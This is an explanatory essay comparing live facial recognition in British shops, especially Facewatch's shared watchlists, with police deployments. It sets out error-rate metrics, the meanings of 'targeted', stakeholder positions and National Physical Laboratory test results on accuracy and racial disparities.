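# Facial recognition in shops and crowds compared with targeted police use

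## How live facial recognition works and what "targeted" means

Facial recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Police forces use it to find wanted and missing people, and shops use it to spot people whom staff suspect of theft or violence. In live facial recognition, a camera films a street or doorway, and within seconds the software compares every face in the video with a watchlist, the set of face images it is searching for. British police forces publish very low error rates for live facial recognition. Whether these rates show that the technology is also accurate in shops, as people often claim, depends a good deal on what they measure and on what "targeted" means when the system scans everyone.

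POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, describes two other ways police use facial recognition, both of which start from a single unknown face. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes a still image from CCTV, a phone or social media after an event and searches for it in the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images and an operator checks them. In an officer-initiated search (police usually say "operator-initiated"), an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and a mobile app compares the photograph with a list of known people.

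In both cases, someone has a reason to identify one particular person. A live search instead checks every passer-by against thousands of known faces, so it covers many more people. In 2024, by POST's count, police forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches, while live systems in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces.

### One pass in front of a camera

Before anyone walks past the camera, officers or shop staff choose an enrolment image for each person they want to find. For the police, this is often a custody photograph. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces in its guidance *Watchlist* (2022) to use the most up-to-date suitable picture they have. The software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. Templates are specific to the algorithm that made them. The College's *Terminology*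 (2022) explains that a force that changes its algorithm has to make new templates from the original pictures.

When a woman walks down a high street towards a police camera, the system cannot use her face until she enters the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where faces are large and sharp enough to compare. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic-standards body, puts the usual requirement at 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. At 80 pixels, a two-megapixel camera covers a strip only about a metre and a half wide. A shop doorway funnels people through a strip that narrow, but on an open street officers have to choose the camera's location carefully.

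The software detects a passer-by's face in several frames of the video and should treat them as one pass, so that one person cannot trigger repeated alerts. It converts the face into a template and compares that template with every entry on the watchlist. In London, the average watchlist held 15,537 entries between September 2024 and May 2025, according to figures cited in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on the Metropolitan Police's policy.

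Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. The Metropolitan Police set theirs at 0.6 in January 2020 and have used 0.64 since late July 2024. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alerts but more misses. The score measures likeness, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. Different suppliers' scores are not on the same scale, so a shop system's "99 per cent similarity" cannot be directly compared with London's 0.64.

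If none of the woman's scores passes the threshold, she will probably never know that anything happened. In the London procedure Holgate and Farbey describe, the system immediately deletes her template and blurs her face in the footage officers see. The force deletes the footage within 31 days.

If a score passes the threshold, the system raises an alert and an officer compares the two images. The officer has to consider whether something like poor light or the angle of the head could have produced the match, and then decides whether to approach her. London's policy forbids officers from treating an alert as an automatic reason to stop someone, although they are generally expected to speak to the person. Under the policy, an alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention.

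A shop system works in much the same way up to the point of the alert. Facewatch, a British company that supplies live facial recognition to retailers, says in its privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, that it runs a second algorithm on each potential match. It alerts the shop only if the similarity is at least 99 per cent or one of its analysts considers the faces a match. Facewatch also states in the notice that a trained employee checks every alert, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company looks at the high-scoring matches before the alerts go out. Someone in the shop then compares the image with the customer and follows the retailer's own procedure, which can range from doing nothing to intervening.

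Facewatch, like the police, immediately deletes the template of an unmatched face. But it keeps pictures of the faces it detects, including unmatched ones, for up to seven days, so that a shop that discovers a theft later can use the suspect's picture to add them to the database.

### What the error rates count

A live system can fail by missing someone who is on the watchlist or by raising an alert for someone who isn't, and each type of failure has its own rate.

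The true positive identification rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that produce a correct alert. Forces cannot measure this rate in ordinary operations because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) therefore has forces add known people, such as police staff, to a test list, send them past the camera and count how many the system correctly identifies.

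The false positive identification rate, which police also call the false alert rate, is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert. The College divides false alerts by everyone who passes and OSAC divides by unlisted people only, but listed people are so rare in a crowd that the two rates are almost the same. A bigger problem is deciding which alerts were false, because if an operator dismisses an alert and nobody speaks to the person, the force records a false alert without finding out who it was.

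OSAC considers it incorrect to sum up a live system's accuracy in a single figure. For example, a system that never raised an alert would have a false positive identification rate of zero but would find nobody.

For a person whom an officer or a security guard has just stopped, the number that matters is a third one, alert precision, which is the share of all alerts that are correct. It can't be calculated from the other two rates alone because it also depends on prevalence, the share of people passing the camera who are on the watchlist. For example, a system might catch 90 per cent of listed people and raise a false alert for 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The College uses these rates in its own illustration, and it thinks forces should accept a false alert rate of no more than 0.1 per cent in most scenarios (London's measured rate is far lower). In this example, 10,000 people pass the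 camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passing | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | about 10 | about 19 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,980 | about 9,981 |

The system gets about 11 people wrong out of 10,000, counting the one it missed, so a press officer could truthfully call it 99.9 per cent accurate. But about ten of its 19 alerts point at the wrong person, so its alert precision is only about 47 per cent.

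### What "targeted" can refer to

A targeted deployment is limited in advance to a defined list, place, time and purpose. Purpose matters mainly because it affects what officers or staff may do after an alert. A claim that a system is targeted could therefore refer to its list, its place, its hours or the response to an alert, and a system can be narrowly limited in one of these respects but not in another. Untargeted scanning is the routine scanning of everyone who enters a place, with no specific reason to expect a listed person there at that time.

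These limits don't prevent passers-by from being scanned. The civil liberties group Statewatch points out in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) that finding the people on a list means checking the face of every person in the area. Across 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the police system extracted and analysed the facial data of 1,707,194 people, according to the figures presented to Holgate and Farbey. All four arrangements below scan everyone, so "targeted" describes only the search.

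Police typically bring the cameras and computers in a van, set up at an authorised spot and leave after a few hours. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a small deployment at Pendleton Precinct on 13 December 2025. Between 12:30 and 16:30, the force scanned 1,824 faces against a watchlist of 2,734 and got no alerts. It had used a watchlist of 9,233 in Manchester city centre the day before. Under College of Policing guidance, a watchlist should be specific to the operation or to a defined policing objective, and loaded no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts.

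**Fixed police cameras.** From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. The force reports in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) that staff monitored the pictures remotely, but that the cameras ran only while officers were on the ground. It made a new watchlist for each deployment and deleted it afterwards. The 173 arrests, at one every 35 minutes, imply about 100 hours of scanning in six months. Only policy limits the hours this tightly, since a camera on a lamppost could stay on after a van would have to leave. The force now plans to put fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026).

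**A shop with its own list.** *Shops' use of live facial recognition* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, describes this arrangement. The retailer lists people it wants to keep out, generally using pictures from their earlier visits, and a camera at the entrance checks everyone who comes in. After an alert, staff or a guard will usually approach the person and tell them to leave. The scanning is confined to one entrance but has no set time limit, because the system checks customers routinely and the list isn't tied to an operation that ends.

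**Shops with a shared list** also receive alerts about people they have never dealt with. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, called the "shared national facial recognition watchlist" a key element of Facewatch's service because it alerts one business to people another has reported. Each entry is shared less widely than "national" suggests. Facewatch's *The UK's leading facial recognition security system* describes the database as "shared by geography". In 2022, Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch's biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion* gave the distances as 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. Facewatch's current privacy notice mentions only a "defined area" relevant to the subscriber and the crime.

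An entry lasts up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm or a threat of either. By July 2026 more than 125 retailers were using the system in thousands of stores, and Facewatch planned to send alerts about the most serious offenders straight to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*.

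| Arrangement | Is the list limited in advance? | Place? | Time? | Response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police van, one afternoon | Yes: made for the deployment, then deleted | Yes: an authorised site | Yes: a few hours | Yes: an officer checks first, and an alert alone should not justify arrest |
| Fixed police cameras | Yes: as for the van | Yes, but the cameras stay | Yes, by policy: only with officers present | Yes: as for the van |
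| Shop with its own list | Partly: people the shop wants to exclude, added as it goes | Yes: the shop | No: routine scanning | By the retailer's own policy |
| Shops with a shared list | Partly: suspects whom any subscriber reports, for up to one or two years | Loosely: participating stores within an area | No: routine scanning | By each retailer's own policy |

The "yes" entries in the police rows need care, because a limit set in advance can still be wide. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records two deployments on 6 January 2026, one in Ilford, in east London, with a list of 16,843, and one in Harrow, in the north-west, with a list of 16,834. List sizes barely differ between boroughs all year. The lists seem likely to share many names, though similar sizes don't prove it, because London's policy lets officers put anyone wanted by the courts or suspected of a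 serious crime on the list for any crime hotspot.

The reason for choosing a place is usually general too. London's policy allows a deployment at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect an event or critical infrastructure, or on specific intelligence that a listed person is likely to be there. Every deployment the force recorded from January to early September 2026 was for a crime hotspot or an event. Officers had grounds to expect crime or a threat to public safety at those places, but not necessarily a particular person.

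A shopkeeper whose list holds only people who have stolen from that shop may well have better reason to expect one of them to come in than the police have to expect someone on their list to pass the camera. Judged by the list alone, the small shop's use can therefore be more targeted than police use. The police clearly have tighter limits on hours and on what may follow an alert.

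## Four views on whether shop and police use differ

Police forces, retailers and campaigners disagree about whether live facial recognition raises the same problem in shops as it does in police use. Some think only the police have the safeguards to justify it. A second group would stop both uses, a third would allow both, and a fourth considers police use more dangerous.

### Shops cannot borrow the police case

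British ministers and police forces defend live facial recognition mainly by pointing to the rules and people around the software. According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), officers need a valid policing reason for each deployment and must set out where and when it will happen. Their powers come from common law, which is made by court decisions, and they must also comply with Acts of Parliament on data protection, human rights and equality. A trained officer checks each alert, so, according to the guide, "the police never rely solely on a machine". Police also create a new watchlist for each operation. On this view, police use is targeted in whom it looks for, where and when it takes place, and how officers respond.

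The defence of police use also relies on published error rates. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, or ten people out of more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. The force says it has arrested nobody because of a false alert. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for London and nationally, said the force wanted to show that "we are using it fairly and without bias".

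The government also cites the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the algorithm that the London and South Wales forces use. The laboratory found an 89 per cent chance that the system would recognise someone on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, the chance of a false match for anyone else was 1 in 6,000 at worst.

Those results apply to one algorithm at particular settings. The government warns in the guide that some companies' algorithms are more accurate than others, and that this one would be less accurate if the police changed their settings. It notes that ten police vans introduced in August 2025 run the same algorithm, which is a reason to expect similar results from them. A shop that uses a different algorithm, threshold or list needs its own figures.

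Ministers and police rarely compare police use of facial recognition with its use in shops, but some lawyers have compared how the law treats the two. After the supermarket chain Asda began a trial in five stores, barristers wrote in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* that companies had not yet faced "the same legal scrutiny" as the police. They were referring to the 2020 *Bridges* case, in which the Court of Appeal examined South Wales Police's deployments in detail.

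The permitted purposes differ too. Page (2026) explains in *Two cameras, two rules* that police may use the technology only for law enforcement purposes, such as preventing crime or protecting public security. Shops can rely on a public interest in preventing "unlawful" acts, which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some retailers have disclosed that they process data on "troublemakers". Parliament and the courts have built a justification around wanted criminals, and it doesn't obviously cover a customer who broke a shop's rules.

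### Stop both

Big Brother Watch campaigns to end live facial recognition in public spaces, "whether by police or private companies" (*Stop Facial Recognition*). The group starts from the British policing principle that people don't have to identify themselves to an officer unless the officer suspects them of something. A live system checks everyone first to find the few people who are wanted. When the Metropolitan Police published the figures above, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch (2025) replied that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects".

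For someone who holds this view, neither a carefully chosen list nor a lower error rate answers the objection.

Big Brother Watch sees facial recognition in shops as the same mass check with fewer protections, and calls it "privatised policing". Staff can accuse a customer without an investigation or any set standard of proof. Other shops can also identify the person from a shared list, whereas a photograph of a known thief behind the till works only in that shop. The group has supported several shoppers who say staff wrongly accused them.

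The British government has proposed new legislation for the police alone. *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) opposes this, arguing that police and company use pose comparable risks to privacy and equality, so stricter rules for police than for companies would be a "perverse outcome". Companies already have more freedom in one respect, because the Human Rights Act does not bind them as it binds public bodies.

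Big Brother Watch also doubts that anyone can keep the two uses apart. The company that maintains Granary Square, near King's Cross station in London, had a secret photo-sharing agreement with the Metropolitan Police for two years. In 2018, Greater Manchester Police secretly ran live facial recognition for six months at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre. In both schemes, the police supplied pictures of people they were looking for, and the private company told them about matches.

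More than 180 organisations and technology experts backed the group's 2023 call for police and companies to stop. In the United States, a coalition similarly asked elected officials and corporate leaders to ban private use, in a letter reported by Common Dreams (2021). The coalition considered private use "just as much of a threat to marginalized communities as government use". Its examples were mostly about employers, such as Amazon, which required delivery drivers to consent to cameras that collect their biometric data.

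Big Brother Watch objects to both shop and police use, but its position distinguishes between them more than its slogan does. If Parliament won't prohibit live police use, the group would accept the European Union's restrictions on it as a minimum. It offers no such fallback for shops, and it writes that facial recognition "should only be used by appropriately trained police or intelligence officers", so it evidently considers the police better qualified to handle the technology.

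### Allow both

Facewatch, the main supplier to British shops, argues that its system treats ordinary customers the same way a police system treats ordinary pedestrians, and that a court has already found this acceptable. It made this argument in *Protecting assets from crime* (2022), a reply to Big Brother Watch's complaint about the supermarket chain Southern Co-op. The company pointed out that in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal considered the effect on each passer-by negligible because the police system discarded the biometric data almost instantly, and wrote that "this is exactly what Facewatch does".

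Facewatch was relying on the part of the judgment that favoured the police. Liberty notes in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the court still found that the South Wales deployments breached privacy, data protection and equality law. Liberty, a human rights organisation, acted as solicitors for Ed Bridges, who brought the case.

People who hold this view think the watchlist is what makes the use targeted. Facewatch says that it rejects reports of merely "unwanted conduct" and requires documented evidence of a crime with a signed witness statement. It also says that it reviews every incident for reasonable grounds to suspect the person. Because of these checks, it considers the people listed to be thieves and objects when campaigners talk of innocent shoppers on watchlists.

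Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner who is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, compares live facial recognition (LFR) with ordinary security cameras in *Why retail needs biometrics*. "CCTV is deep sea trawling, LFR is spear fishing," he writes. CCTV records everyone and may keep the footage for a long time, whereas he says a live system doesn't keep a picture of anyone it isn't looking for. But Facewatch's own system keeps pictures of unmatched shoppers for several days.

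Sampson is also dismissive of objections to police use. If people don't trust the police with a new tool, he writes, "the problem isn't the technology". He thinks shops have an additional reason to use facial recognition, because they can prevent harm by keeping a violent person out. A shopkeeper is entitled to withdraw someone's invitation to enter, but staff watching CCTV struggle to spot the few people they want to exclude.

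This argument rests largely on how often shop workers face violence or abuse. The British Retail Consortium, the industry's trade body, counts about 2,000 such incidents a day, according to Biometric Update's *Retail facial recognition prospects boosted by Facewatch feature, NZ privacy guidance* (2025). The frozen-food chain Iceland said it followed a "robust due diligence process" before adopting Facewatch, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch comes under the public eye again*.

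Retailers can also claim some support from the regulator and the public. In 2025 the ICO told reporters that retailers have a legitimate interest in using the technology against crimes such as shoplifting, according to Biometric Update's *UK sees mixed messages on facial recognition in retail*. In a 2023 statement, however, it had asked whether people really need to have their faces scanned when buying milk and frozen peas. In a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults, 69.5 per cent supported using facial recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect shop workers, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*. A Home Office survey found that two in three people support police use. The results are close, but Facewatch commissioned the YouGov survey, which asked about the most sympathetic purpose.

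Retailers disagree about live facial recognition. Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary inquiry into shoplifting that the Co-op had no plans to use it because the company "cannot see what intervention it would drive helpfully". He worried that staff who confronted people after an alert would face more violence. Big Brother Watch quotes his evidence to argue that shops should not use the technology.

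### Stricter rules for police

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, agrees that police and shops are different but thinks the police are the greater danger. In 2021 it proposed a ban on all government use and strict limits on private use. Its main reason is the power of the state: "Police have unparalleled discretion to use violence and intrude on liberties."

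After an alert, a shop can usually only watch a customer or tell them to leave, whereas a police officer can detain and arrest people. A government can also use cameras in many places to learn where a person goes. EFF warns that pictures taken outside places of worship, clinics and homes can reveal people's religious, political and sexual relationships. It says Baltimore police used facial recognition against protesters as early as 2015.

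Better accuracy would not remove this danger and might increase it, since a system that always recognised people would be better at following them. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, says EFF considers the technology too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not".

EFF doesn't want to ban private use, because a ban would also cover phone locks and the research that exposed racial bias in facial recognition. When Portland, Oregon, banned both government use and private use in places open to the public, EFF supported only the ban on government use. For private use, it wants laws that require companies to get written consent before they collect a faceprint and to delete it within a fixed period, and that let people sue companies that violate their rights. EFF (2024) repeated its support for this kind of regulation.

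EFF's limits are much less lenient towards shops than they sound. EFF "strongly opposes" stores scanning everyone who enters, and says a written consent rule would prevent this. A shoplifter is unlikely to sign a consent form, so EFF's limits would have almost the same effect as Big Brother Watch's ban on a shop that wants to search for suspected thieves.

In Britain, Liberty comes close to this view. It wants police use of live facial recognition banned by default, with exceptions only for serious needs and only with independent authorisation. It does not currently ask for the same law to cover retailers, for whom "something separate may be more appropriate". But it would apply the police rules to anything a private system passes on for law enforcement.

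That condition could soon become important because Facewatch plans to send alerts to the police. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, told the shopkeepers' magazine Asian Trader that retailers want "one trusted platform" for their staff and the police.

The government also wants more detailed rules for the police, but partly so that they can use facial recognition more, whereas EFF wants a special rule to end police use. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a Home Office paper, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, acknowledged questions about "the state's powers to process its citizens' biometric data" and wrote that the police need a more specific legal framework to use the technology "at significantly greater scale". TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that she promised new laws after critics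 complained of an "alarming escalation".

### Premises the views share

Each pair of views has at least one premise in common, even where the conclusions are opposed.

| Pair of views | Shared premise | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Shops cannot borrow the police case / Stop both | Shops lack the safeguards that the police have | Whether the police safeguards are good enough |
| Shops cannot borrow the police case / Allow both | Scanning innocent people can be acceptable if the system deletes their templates at once and a person checks each alert | Whether shops' lists and checks are as good as those of the police |
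| Shops cannot borrow the police case / Stricter rules for police | The operator's legal powers matter, so the law may treat police and shops differently | Whether police powers are a reason for trust or for tighter limits |
| Stop both / Allow both | An innocent person undergoes much the same scan in a street and in a shop | Whether that scan is a serious intrusion or a negligible one |
| Stop both / Stricter rules for police | Scanning people without their consent does harm even when every match is correct | Whether private use needs a ban or a consent rule |
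| Allow both / Stricter rules for police | A shop can do less to a person than the state can | Whether a shop may therefore scan customers without consent |

Facewatch played down the consequences of being on its list by quoting Southern Co-op, which said that staff would ask a banned shopper to leave and approach others to offer help. Sampson contrasts George Orwell's state-controlled cameras with "private shopkeepers" who want a safe shop. EFF would accept that the state is more dangerous, but not that this entitles a shop to scan its customers.

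### Three questions that divide them

Accuracy measured in police use may not carry over to shops. Sampson treats accuracy mainly as a property of the algorithm and says some providers' products are over 99.99 per cent accurate, but he doesn't specify which error rate he means. In 2022, however, Facewatch responded to Big Brother Watch's finding that 87 per cent of matches in the Metropolitan Police's trials were wrong by objecting that the figure was "for police use" and more than four years old. The objection was fair, but it applies equally to police figures that show high accuracy.

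Some officials doubt the police figures even for police use. Brian Plastow, Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner, said that forces in England and Wales are "marking their own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Accuracy matters most in the disagreement between people who would allow only police use and people who would allow both. Big Brother Watch and EFF would oppose even an accurate system.

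People also disagree about whether they can trust the list and the response to an alert. The government says police watchlists contain people wanted by the police or the courts, but Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said most people the London system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Metropolitan Police also lists people such as sex offenders and stalkers to check whether they are obeying court orders. People may see this as a sensible use of the list or an expansion of it, depending on what they think the list is for.

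In shops, the dispute is about who checks accusations against customers. A former security guard said that staff can maliciously add people to Facewatch's list, and that he knew of 10 to 15 cases. Sampson told Biometric Update that the system has strict rules and safeguards against misuse, and that retailers' staff decide what to do after an alert "using their own policies and procedures". If so, Facewatch can vouch for its list and its matches, but not for how staff then treat the customer.

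The remaining question is what legal authority each operator should need. Police rely on common law powers and shops rely on a condition in data protection law. Parliament has not passed an Act specifically on live facial recognition for either. The Home Office proposed legislation for law enforcement only, though it said it would consider whether other organisations should "have due regard" to the new rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, wants the rules to cover any organisation engaged in "law enforcement, public safety or crime prevention", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

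Page would go further and restrict all live facial recognition in public places, including shops, to the purposes for which the police may now use it. He expects this to make little difference to most retailers, who already justify their systems on grounds of safety and theft. But it would stop them from using the technology against people who have only broken house rules. He gives the example of someone who walks past a police van into a supermarket and is scanned by both systems within a few minutes. If there is a false match, the person's options for redress depend on which system produced it.

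## What tests and records of police deployments show

Evidence on the accuracy of police live facial recognition comes from tests with volunteers and from police logs of real deployments. Researchers know who the volunteers are, so they can count how many the system misses, but they can arrange only a few thousand walks past the camera. The logs cover millions of faces, but nobody knows who most of those people were.

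### A test at five police deployments

The newest of these tests is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory, which is responsible for the UK's measurement standards, ran it for two national policing bodies. The test used video from five police deployments in summer 2022, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in central Cardiff.

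The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from the police cadets and from agencies that supply actors and extras. They mixed with the ordinary crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each. Staff scanned a volunteer's numbered badge after every walk, so the laboratory knew who had made each of the 3,988 walks.

The laboratory then played the video through the Corsight software twice. In one run, the watchlist contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, called "filler" images. The laboratory counted how often the software picked out the right volunteer. In the other run, the watchlist contained only the filler images, so any alert for a volunteer was a mistake. The laboratory ignored alerts for ordinary passers-by because it couldn't check them.

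At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software found the volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks and raised seven false alerts, a false positive identification rate of about 0.17 per cent. Police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 images, and a shorter list gives each face fewer chances of a false match. The laboratory therefore divided the rate by ten to get its headline figure of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. Its figure for a list of 1,800 is 1 in 57,000.

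| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts in 3,988 walks | Volunteers who had a false alert | Expected false alert rate with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

The seven false alerts at threshold 55 involved only three people. The averages for each demographic group imply that the software mistook one Black woman for somebody else on five of her ten walks, and one Asian man and one Black man once each. Without her, the overall false alert rate would have been about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700. The laboratory puts the standard error at 0.13 percentage points, three-quarters of the rate.

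There were no false alerts at a threshold of 63, but the true rate could still be above zero. If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore usually treat 3/*n* as the upper limit after *n* trials without an event. The limit for 3,988 walks is about 1 in 1,300 with the full list, or 1 in 13,000 with 18,000 images. The laboratory's "below 1 in 20,000" is a reasonable best guess, but the test can't rule out a higher rate.

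Even this limit is too optimistic, because ten walks by the same person are not ten independent trials, so it is safer to count people. None of the 401 volunteers had a false alert at threshold 63, and the same rule gives an upper limit of about 1 person in 130 having one against the full list. A test this size is too small to confirm a rate as low as the 1 in several hundred thousand that London reports.

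The test also made it fairly easy to find the volunteers. Their enrolment images were sharp, evenly lit, face-on photographs without glasses, taken on the same day as the video, whereas a real custody photograph may be years old. The laboratory told volunteers to walk through the zone of recognition and not to look down at their phones, though they could wear hats and sunglasses. All five days were bright and sunny. Even so, the software found them on 84 per cent of walks on one Oxford Street day and 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus, the lowest and highest daily rates, and a statistically significant difference.

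### When the laboratory calls software equitable

At threshold 55, the software found Black men most often (94 per cent) and white men least often (86 per cent), but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women.

False alerts were much more unevenly distributed. At threshold 50, ten people had false alerts, and none of them was white. Black women made up 15 per cent of the volunteers, but the group averages imply that they had 16 of the 21 false alerts.

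The laboratory considers software equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant or are too small to matter in practice. It judges whether they matter using the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 false alert in 1,000 passes. At threshold 50 with 18,000 images, it expects a false alert on about 1 in 375 passes by Black women, so it judges the software inequitable. With 1,800 images at the same threshold, it expects about 1 in 3,700, so it judges the same software equitable.

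The shorter list would produce fewer false alerts overall, but Black women would still have them far more often than white people. Whether software is "equitable" in this sense therefore depends on how it is set up, and the result may not hold for a shop or police force with a longer list or a lower threshold.

At threshold 55, the laboratory judges the software equitable with both lists because the differences were not statistically significant. But only three people were affected, and the laboratory notes that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference. I read the verdict as meaning that the test detected no difference, which is a much weaker claim than that no difference exists.

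### The software London uses

The Metropolitan Police use different software, NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. Mansfield (2023) tested it for the laboratory in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, using the same street video and almost the same volunteers. The government's figures of 89 per cent of listed people found and 1 false alert in 6,000 come from this test. Earlier versions of NeoFace had performed much worse, finding about 72 per cent of listed people and raising a false alert for about 1 person in 1,000, even with much shorter lists.

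Both of the government's figures are for a threshold of 0.60, but London now uses 0.64. At 0.64, Mansfield recorded no false alerts against 178,000 filler images, but the software found the volunteers on only 79 per cent of their walks. Quoting the 89 per cent next to London's recent false alert rate therefore combines results from two different settings. The drop from 89 to 79 per cent may slightly overstate the effect of the higher threshold, because Mansfield reached 89 per cent only after adjusting how the software detects faces. With the original settings, the software found the volunteers on 85 per cent of their walks at 0.60.

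The software also found fewer volunteers in crowds: 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, compared with 91 per cent when the street was quieter. On the busiest day, it found 91 per cent of people taller than 170 centimetres but 77 per cent of shorter people, probably because others were blocking the camera's view of them.

As with Corsight, racial differences in false alerts became clear at lower thresholds. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers who had a false alert were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

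### Millions of faces in London

The Metropolitan Police annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 covers about 3.15 million faces and 2,077 alerts, of which the force counts ten as false. The force publicises a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is a share of all faces. The ten false alerts were about 0.5 per cent of all alerts, so alert precision was about 99.5 per cent.

South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that 87.5 per cent of facial recognition alerts in 2020 were false, though that percentage could come from as few as eight alerts.

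The Metropolitan Police logged 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, all with a threshold of 0.64. One watchlist had 14,874 entries, and the rest had between about 16,800 and 18,800. The table below gives approximate totals, added up from the log entries, and also includes a trial by the British Transport Police, who police the railways.

| Record | Faces | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false | Arrests |
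|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.15 million | 2,077 | 10 | 315,000 | 0.5% | 962 |
| London, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 270,000 | 0.6% | 1,500 |
| Railway stations in London, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 330,000 | 100% | 0 |

The London rates barely changed between periods. However, the force counts an alert as false only if it establishes that the alert was false, and the 2026 log also contains about 50 "unconfirmed" true alerts, presumably cases where the match looked right but officers never established who the person was. If all of these were wrong, about 2.3 per cent of alerts would have been false, which is still low but almost four times the confirmed share.

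A correct alert often doesn't lead to an arrest. In the 2024–25 figures, police made 46 arrests for every 100 alerts. In Croydon on 15 October 2026, for example, the system raised 17 correct alerts, and officers made seven arrests and took no action in eight cases. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 people arrested in 2024–25 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force.

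The smaller record of Greater Manchester Police is consistent with London's. In five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026, the force scanned about 86,000 faces against lists of roughly 9,000 and recorded 42 alerts, none of them false. But 86,000 faces are too few to rule out a false alert rate of 1 in 29,000, about ten times London's.

Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts in London in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

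Ten cases is a small sample, and whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on the ethnic mix of the people scanned, which the force's log doesn't record. If 30 per cent of them were Black and everyone was equally likely to have a false alert, the chance that at least eight of the ten would be Black is less than 1 in 600. That chance reaches 5 per cent, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, only if about half the people scanned were Black.

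I find the force's reply unconvincing without figures for the crowd, but the imbalance doesn't show that the software is at fault. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a watchlist's demographic make-up can also affect who gets false alerts.

### The people the cameras miss

In its railway trial, the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Because deployment logs can't count missed people, they can't show whether the cameras failed to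 recognise people on the watchlist or whether none passed by.

This trial had fewer false alerts per face than the Metropolitan Police's deployments. The log would look the same whether nobody on the list used those stations while the cameras were running or some did and the system missed them.

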